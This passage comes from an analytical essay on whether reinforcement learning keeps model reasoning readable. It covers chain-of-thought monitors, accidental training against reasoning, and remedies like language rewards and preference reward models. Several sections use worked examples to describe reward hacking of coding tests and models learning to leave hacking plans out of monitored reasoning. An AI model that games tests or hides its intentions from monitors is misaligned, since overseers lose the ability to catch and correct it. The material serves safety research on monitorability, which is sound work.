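In Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier experiment, by contrast, the learned verifier read complete solutions, and the solutions stayed readable. The experiment is still good evidence for the direct version, but only for training recipes in which the learned model reads all the text.

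### Why developers leave reasoning ungraded

DeepSeek wanted to avoid disturbing the reasoning, while other developers have a safety motive because they use the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or ask a person to review it. Korbak and colleagues point out that reasoning may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out.

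Grading the reasoning could remove information about what the model plans to do. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 40% of the time, while a hack that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs passes 90% of the time. A grader subtracts 1 point whenever the reasoning contains an explicit plan to hack.

| What the model does | Average reward, reasoning ungraded | Average reward, reasoning graded |
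|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hack, with the plan stated | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Hack, with the plan left out | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The developer wants the penalty to favour the honest attempt, but the silent hack earns more. Without the penalty, the model gains nothing by hiding its plan, so a monitor can still catch the stated hacks and the developer can repair the tests. The example assumes the model can hack equally well without writing the plan down. If silent hacks passed less than 40% of the time, the penalty would work as intended.

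According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. The rule about graders also doesn't cover imitation, which OpenAI had applied directly to o3's reasoning during safety training.

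Raters who dislike garbled text would probably also dislike a stated plan to cheat, so a reward model trained on their choices might favour clear reasoning that leaves the plan out. That reasoning would be easier to follow but less useful to a monitor. Developers who want honest reasoning therefore have a reason to reward only the answer, even though rewarding the reasoning might have kept it legible.

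### How a reward on the answer changes the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't shield it from training, because the reward for a response changes the probability of every token in it. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can show which reasoning gains. Write c for the reasoning and s for the summary, and suppose that the reward r depends only on s. Adding up the probabilities of all responses that begin with the same reasoning gives

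p(c) = q(c) × V(c) / Z

where q(c) is the reference policy's probability of writing that reasoning, and V(c) is the average of exp(r(s)/β) over the summaries that the reference policy writes after it. Strange reasoning therefore loses ground to clear reasoning only if it leads to worse summaries.

For example, suppose a policy writes clear reasoning half the time and shorthand half the time. Clear reasoning leads to a good summary 80% of the time, and shorthand 60% of the time. The reward model gives a good summary 1 and a poor one 0. With β at 0.2, the best policy writes clear reasoning 57% of the time. If the reward model also read the reasoning and took off 1 point for shorthand, the best policy would write clear reasoning 99.5% of the time.

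The same selection can remove stated intentions from reasoning that no grader has read. Suppose half of a model's hacks follow reasoning that states the plan, and the grader reads only the answer and rejects any hack it notices. Because answers tend to follow from the reasoning, the grader notices 60% of the hacks that follow a stated plan but only 20% of the others. It therefore accepts 40% of the openly planned hacks and 80% of the others. If training preserves the proportions among accepted responses, the openly planned share of hacks falls from 50% to 33%. After five such rounds, with the reference policy replaced each time, it falls to 3%. Hacks might become rarer overall, but a monitor would find much less evidence of those that remained.

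The figures here are invented, and the size of this effect depends on how closely answers follow reasoning. But the effect matters for OpenAI's guidelines, which also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their tests. These penalties can favour models that hide their plans, even if the graders never see the reasoning. Repairing the test avoids this side effect, because the hack then fails whether or not the model states it.

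Training on answers can affect the reasoning in a second way. The formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every word it writes. Only the text so far, including the tags that separate reasoning from answers, distinguishes the two for the network. An update that makes frank admissions less likely in the answer may therefore make them less likely in the reasoning too, an effect called spillover.

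Spillover could also help to keep reasoning readable. A reward model that scores only summaries trains the network to write prose that raters like, and some of that style may carry over into the reasoning. The direct version of the claim could then hold in a weaker form, because the reward model would influence text it never scores. How much carries over would depend on how sharply the network separates the reasoning from the summary. If it separated them completely, it could write polished summaries after unreadable reasoning. Maths training with a checker lacks even this weak influence.

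### Reasoning can lose information without a grader

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* examines what happens to reasoning during training, though it measures the reasoning's usefulness to a monitor more than its readability. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. The researchers found that models which reasoned for longer tended to be more monitorable, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to reduce monitorability much.

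That was an average, and readers of the study pointed out that on some tasks that o3 and GPT-5.1 could do with less reasoning, the reasoning got shorter during training and monitorability fell. OpenAI has since reported that its newer model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

A later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, described in the business magazine Inc. Russia, found that newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. The researchers attribute this partly to greater ability and partly to the models' architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A large model that writes little can match a smaller model that writes a lot. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that handles millions of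 requests has a financial reason to prefer brief reasoning.

Several of these influences would operate even if no grader read the reasoning. They also differ from drift in style, because a model can leave out most of its working and still write the rest in plain English.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's Claude models are the usual example of reasoning that stays in clear English after a great deal of reinforcement learning. But they are weaker evidence that checkers don't cause drift, because Anthropic's rewards sometimes depended on that reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures of this from its system cards and risk reports.

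| Model | What Anthropic disclosed, as Redwood Research describes it | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Reasoning exposed to the oversight signal, apparently because Anthropic's priorities on this were unclear | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed reasoning, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another technical error, which went unnoticed for a long time | Not given |
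| Claude Mythos Preview | The same unnoticed error | About 8% of episodes |

A reader's comment under the post quotes a statement that limits the larger error to three areas: tasks using graphical computer interfaces, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it also supervised reasoning directly, and on purpose, during reinforcement learning until the Claude 4.5 models. Before reinforcement learning, the Claude 4.5 models still learned to imitate earlier models' reasoning, so they could have inherited a style shaped by direct rewards.

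Reasoning that is exposed to the grader doesn't always affect the reward. A checker might receive the whole response but score only the boxed number. If a language model grades the response, the reasoning can easily influence the score, even when the grader's instructions concern only the result. The share of exposed episodes is therefore an upper limit on the share in which the reward depended directly on the reasoning.

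Redwood Research suggests testing which rewards depend on the reasoning by changing only the reasoning in a sample of training episodes and checking whether the score changes. Reading the exact input to the reward function for 100 random episodes would also probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of missing all of them would be about one in 4,000. The smaller error, at a rate of 0.01%, would have been much harder to find this way. A sample of 100 episodes would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would have required about 30,000.

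### Why Claude's clear reasoning is ambiguous

Claude's clear English fits the direct version of the claim, at least for the models whose reasoning Anthropic supervised directly. But the later models could also have learned clear English by imitating earlier ones or through spillover from rewards on their answers. The accidental exposures may have contributed a little or nothing.

In an appendix to the Redwood post, one researcher guesses that the accidents were not the main influence. He thinks Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the answer, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, so ordinary rewards on answers put significant pressure on the reasoning too. He also suspects that the examples used to start off the reasoning include some in which a model clearly reasoned about something without writing it down.

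Schoen, who argues that reasoning drifts by default, also thinks that leakage from answers to reasoning has affected every Claude model. If so, no Claude model shows how reasoning develops without such pressure. nostalgebraist instead takes the Claude 4.5 models as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce readable reasoning if it starts from good text. Both interpretations fit what Anthropic has disclosed, because the starting text for those models came from models whose reasoning Anthropic had supervised. Distinguishing them would require a model that started with clear reasoning from another source and was then trained with rewards that put no pressure on its reasoning.

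Claude's reasoning may also be less informative than it looks. The same Redwood researcher guesses that Claude models put much less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do. The post cites OpenAI's o3, which openly described its intention to misbehave, although its reasoning was full of stray words. If the guess is right, o3's reasoning was more useful to a monitor than Claude's, even though its prose was stranger. But the models' training differed in many ways, and OpenAI's newer models have since become harder to monitor.

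The researcher expects training against reasoning to change mainly what a model writes down when it could do the task without written reasoning. On a hard problem, the model still needs its working, so much of that working should remain. This resembles OpenAI's results, where monitorability fell on tasks that needed less reasoning. A model's reasoning on difficult maths could therefore look clear and complete even if the model left out its intentions on an easy office task.

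Anthropic's larger error allows a partial test because it affected only some kinds of task. The reader who quoted the three areas wondered whether Claude's control over its own reasoning differs between them and software engineering, where the error apparently didn't occur. Researchers could also compare how legible the reasoning is. If it were clearer or less candid on office tasks than on similar coding tasks, the exposure would be a plausible cause. If there were no difference, the exposure might have had no effect, or its effect might have spread to every task through the shared weights.

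## Adding readability back into training and what it costs

If reasoning becomes hard to read because training with automatic checkers lacks something, adding it should make the reasoning readable again. Developers have tried readable examples, rewards for staying in one language, filters on the training data and preference reward models. They usually measured the effect on accuracy or language mixing, and rarely checked whether people could follow the text.

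### Starting from readable examples

DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on examples of readable reasoning, called cold-start data, before any reinforcement learning. The examples started as correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, excluding any that mixed languages. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports that human annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model used their versions as a guide to rewrite more examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final answer, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short solution to each problem.

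The motive was mainly commercial, because users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking aloud. DeepSeek warns that this style can also lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also had reasons to expect lower accuracy, since its researchers suspected that imitating human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model could discover, and that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond those patterns.

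The published scores show how accuracy changed at each stage. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the versions before the finished DeepSeek-R1. AIME and CNMO are American and Chinese mathematics competitions, and Codeforces is a programming contest site.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Checkers only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 1444 |
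| Dev1 | Cold-start examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 1534 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus checkers and a language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 1687 |
| Dev3 | New start from the base model, 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 1746 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Dev3 plus the last reinforcement learning stage | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 2029 |

Dev1 did much worse than DeepSeek-R1-Zero at maths. DeepSeek blames the small number of cold-start examples, the readable solutions Dev1 was trained to imitate, but Dev1 hadn't yet had any reinforcement learning. Imitating those few thousand solutions raised the AIME score by more than 40 points from the base model's 15.6% at the start of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

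Dev2 is a fairer comparison with DeepSeek-R1-Zero because it also trained on checkers. Its AIME score was 4 points lower, or about one question out of 30. It also scored 5 points lower on GPQA and 14 points lower on CNMO, but its Codeforces rating was 243 points higher. These differences don't isolate the effect of the readable start, because DeepSeek also rewarded Dev2 for keeping to one language, and the two runs may have differed in length.

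Other developers found that imitation before reinforcement learning improved accuracy. *MiMo* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on a 7-billion-parameter model, compares reinforcement learning from the base model with reinforcement learning from a version that had first imitated about 500,000 examples. The second model did better on all five tests, scoring 68.2% against 56.4% on AIME 2024. A third model, lightly fine-tuned to learn only the answer format, started ahead of the one trained directly from the base model but fell behind it after 500 steps. In *Magistral*, a 24-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone and 70.7% when it had first imitated a larger model's reasoning. Starting from examples therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy, but these scores don't measure how easy the reasoning was to follow.

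### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek's second remedy is a language reward applied throughout reinforcement learning. It is the number of words in the target language divided by the total number of words in the reasoning. If the model answers an English question with 1,000 words of reasoning, 10 of them Chinese, the reward is 990/1,000, or 0.99. Reasoning entirely in Chinese would get 0.

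DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward, in which a correct answer to a maths problem is worth 1. The ten-word phrase therefore lowers the reward by only 0.01, and including it still raises the expected reward if it makes a correct answer more likely by over one percentage point. Switching completely to Chinese lowers the reward by 1, as much as getting the answer wrong.

GRPO changes this calculation. For each question, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses, subtracted their average reward from each reward, and divided the result by the standard deviation. If 8 of the 16 are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a correct answer gets about +1 and a wrong one about −1. The Chinese phrase lowers a response's score by only 0.02.

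If all 16 answers are correct and only one response contains the phrase, the standard deviation is 0.0024. The mixed response then gets −3.9, the same score as a single wrong answer among 15 correct ones. So the language reward has the most effect on problems the model always solves and the least on those it often gets wrong, even though models tend to mix languages more on harder problems. Training on easy problems might still reduce mixing on hard ones, because the model uses the same weights for both.

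In DeepSeek's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, described earlier, language consistency held steady only with the reward. Accuracy on a maths benchmark was comparable with and without the reward, but accuracy on a coding benchmark was slightly lower with it. DeepSeek plotted these results without stating the size of the drop, which it accepted because the output was more readable.

In the run without the reward, the model had learned from cleaned, single-language reasoning examples but still began to mix languages during reinforcement learning with checkers. Preventing this kind of drift took pressure during reinforcement learning itself, and a reward based on a simple word count was enough. That weakens the case that only a learned model of human preferences can keep a policy in one language.

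The word count measures only a small part of readability. A phrase such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" gets the full reward because every word is English. The remedy also covered few languages. All of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English, and DeepSeek says that DeepSeek-R1 may reason and answer in English when a user writes in another language.

### Filtering the examples

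DeepSeek's third remedy was to remove unreadable reasoning from the data for its second round of fine-tuning. Dev2 generated several responses to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read", so DeepSeek also removed reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This process produced about 600,000 of the 800,000 examples.

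Dev2 had trained with the language reward, but its responses still needed filtering, so the reward hadn't removed all the language mixing. The filter couldn't remove all of it either. If 20% of responses mix languages and a filter catches 90% of those, about 2.4% of the remaining responses are still mixed. This may partly explain why a distilled model that Li and colleagues tested still mixed languages.

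A filter also changes only what the next model imitates, not what reinforcement learning rewards afterwards, and language mixing came back in DeepSeek-R1's last stage. The filter's effect on accuracy is hard to judge because it was only one of several changes. Dev3 learned from the filtered examples and scored higher than Dev2 on all four tests in the table, so the filter can't have removed much that the model needed.

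### Language rules at Xiaomi and Mistral

Xiaomi also saw language mixing when it trained its base model directly on checkers, and it added a penalty to the reward. *MiMo* reports that the penalty was hard to design. A program can easily spot Chinese characters in an English response, but unwanted English in a Chinese response is much harder to detect because equations and code contain English words anyway. The penalty didn't fully stop the mixing, and it created a risk that the model would always answer in English, whatever the language of the question.

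The rule creates this risk because a Chinese solution can lose points for a function name or a line of code, which makes English the safe choice. A human rater could in principle catch this, since the wrong language would be obvious to a reader, but a learned judge can still fail. M-Thinker, described earlier, paired a learned judge with a language check, and the policy exploited both. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* attributes this to the check, which reduced a whole response to a yes-or-no decision.

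Mistral used a similar yes-or-no check and reports much better results. In early experiments without any language rule, its models often wrote coherent text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, which Mistral thought users would dislike. To prevent this, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. During training, a program removed formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, then classified the language of each part. The response earned an extra 0.1 reward if all three matched. According to *Magistral*, the model then followed the user's language with "minimal code-switching" and could reason in languages outside the translated set.

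The reward for matching languages is weak. A correct answer adds 0.9 and matching languages adds 0.1, so reasoning in another language increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage points. A classifier that picks one language for a whole text would also probably miss a single foreign phrase. This reward therefore seems unlikely to explain the good result on its own.

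Two other features probably helped. Mistral's instructions told the model to write its thoughts in the user's language, and training started from a chat model that had already learned to follow instructions. Xiaomi's mixing appeared in a run that started from a base model. Mistral didn't report a run with only one of these features, so we can't tell which mattered. But its result shows that a developer can train on checkers without a KL penalty or a preference reward model and end up with little language mixing.

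Reasoning in the user's language may lower accuracy. Mistral's larger model solved 73.6% of the AIME 2024 problems in English, but its scores on the six translations ranged from 63.7% in Chinese to 69.3% in Spanish. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may be responsible, but the model that Mistral started from showed a similar drop.

The experiments with restricted scripts and blocked tokens, described earlier, suggest that constraining a model's language affects accuracy differently depending on the language. Wang and colleagues ask whether mixing languages is undesirable when the question is in a language with little training data, and Li and colleagues recommend caution about rigid language constraints. Rewarding a model for reasoning in the user's language makes the reasoning easier for that user to read, but it may make the answers less accurate.

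### Bringing back a preference reward model

If RLHF kept text human-like because it used a learned reward model, adding one to training that uses checkers should restore that effect. DeepSeek added one, but used it only for the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final stage to limit reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this reward hacking as a rising reward from the helpfulness model while performance on Codeforces problems fell. It plots both curves but gives no examples of the text, so it is unclear whether the responses became strange or just worse at programming.

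This was over-optimization, and it happened even though the run also used checkers that rewarded correct code. The model's programming got worse while its general answers scored higher. DeepSeek concluded that no reliable reward model exists for tasks such as writing, so for those tasks it relied on examples from human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. This is the indirect version of the claim in practice, with the short run limiting how far the model could move.

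The final stage made answers more appealing. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses with reference answers, the win rate rose from 62.1% for Dev3 to 87.6% for DeepSeek-R1. The judge saw only the final summary, which was also the only part that DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored, so the improvement is not evidence about the reasoning.

One way to combine the two rewards is to add the reward model's score to the checker's reward on the same response. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe from Lambert and his collaborators, tested this by training on school maths problems with six strengths of KL penalty. The checker's reward alone led to better results on the maths test, and adding the score made the results noisier, especially the average across all the tests. The researchers advise against adding the score.

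One possible reason is that reward model scores and checker rewards are on different scales. The reward model in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* has scores with a standard deviation of about 13.6. If a developer added these scores unscaled to a checker's reward of 1 for a correct answer, an ordinary difference in style would easily outweigh correctness. Tulu 3 used a different reward model and gave 10 points for a correct answer, so the problem may have been milder there.

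Keeping the rewards on separate prompts seems to work better. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* mainly trains models to write out reasoning before answering ordinary user requests, with a preference reward model that scores only the answer. In one experiment, the researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned from examples to write out its reasoning, and trained it for 120 steps on chat requests, on maths problems with a checker, or on batches that alternated between the two. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 gives the model's win rate against reference answers, and WildBench runs from −100 to 100, where 0 means the model's answers are as good as GPT-4's.

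| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 29.7% | −1.6 |
| Chat requests with a reward model | 19.4% | 52.3% | 38.1 |
| Alternating chat and maths | 24.0% | 39.0% | 33.2 |
| Maths problems with a checker | 24.7% | 28.5% | −1.8 |

With alternating batches, the model made nearly all of the improvement on maths and most of it on WildBench, but less than half on AlpacaEval 2. Each kind of prompt got only half the training steps, so somewhat smaller gains were likely anyway.

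The reward model was also easy to exploit. In another test, the researchers added half a standard deviation to the score of any answer that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, 96% of the reasoning model's answers contained it, compared with 19% for a model trained to answer directly. By step 100, both had reached about 95%. Even with no planted flaw, ordinary preference training made the reasoning model praise its own answers more often and end with more offers of further help. A reward model can pull answers away from how people write even if it keeps the text fluent.

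Neither project tested whether a preference reward kept the reasoning readable. The Tulu 3 experiments on checkers tracked reward, accuracy, KL distance and response length. The researchers who trained on chat requests asked a language model to describe how the reasoning changed. Before reinforcement learning, the model being trained usually planned section by section. Afterwards, it listed the constraints in the request, grouped ideas by theme and went back to revise earlier parts of its plan. The language model describing these changes could evidently follow the reasoning well enough to do so, but its description doesn't measure how legible the reasoning was.

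Some of these models would suit such a test because they are base models that the researchers trained on chat requests without fine-tuning them first. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in a similar way, but with automatic checkers. The chat runs used the same KL coefficient of 0.001, and the reasoning grew longer during training. If it stayed readable, a preference reward on the answer alone might be enough to keep reasoning readable. But these runs lasted only 120 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so readable text at the end would be weak evidence that the effect lasts in longer training.

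### What each remedy holds fixed

The remedies differ in which property of the text they control and in whether they keep acting as training continues.

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | Effect on accuracy | Under further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on readable examples | The style at the start | Unclear at DeepSeek, better at Xiaomi and Mistral | Language mixing can return |
| DeepSeek's language reward | The share of words in the target language | Little change in maths, slight loss in coding | Stable while the reward applies |
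| Mistral's language check | The main language of each part | 4 to 10 points lower on translated problems, much like the starting model | Little mixing in the finished model |
| Xiaomi's penalty | The absence of foreign words | Not reported | Some mixing remained |
| Filtering | The examples the next model imitates | Not measured separately | Mixing returned in the last stage |
| Preference reward model on the answer | The appeal of the answer | Coding got worse in long runs | DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps |

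None of these remedies controls whether the reasoning makes sense to a reader throughout training. Fine-tuning comes closest, because human annotators can judge every aspect of the examples, but it acts only at the start of training. A language reward acts at every step but counts only words. A faulty server may have distorted DeepSeek-R1's published legibility score, so the score doesn't settle how well combining the two worked. The prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues rewarded text that a reader could check, but it lowered accuracy.

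A model that starts out readable might stay so for longer if the KL penalty kept pulling the policy back to that starting point. The penalty did little of this in DeepSeek-R1's training, because DeepSeek kept replacing the reference policy. In the first reinforcement learning stage, the reference was initially the model that had just been trained to imitate readable examples, but DeepSeek replaced it after 400 steps. If DeepSeek kept the same schedule in the final stage, it had replaced the reference three times before the preference rewards began at step 1,300 of 1,700. By then, the penalty would have been keeping the policy close to whatever style remained after training with the checkers.

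Tulu 3 used a fixed reference policy instead. Its training on checkers came after fine-tuning and preference training, and the KL penalty measured distance from the model produced by those stages. For the final 8-billion-parameter model, β was 0.05 and a correct answer earned 10 points, which is equivalent to a β of 0.005 for a reward of 1, five times DeepSeek's value. In *Tulu 3*'s tests, models that moved further from the starting point usually had lower average scores across the other tasks, even though a checker gave the reward. A fixed reference can therefore protect general abilities as well as style, so developers have a reason to keep one even when they trust the checker. It is unknown how strong the penalty must be to preserve readability, but the one in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment was too weak.
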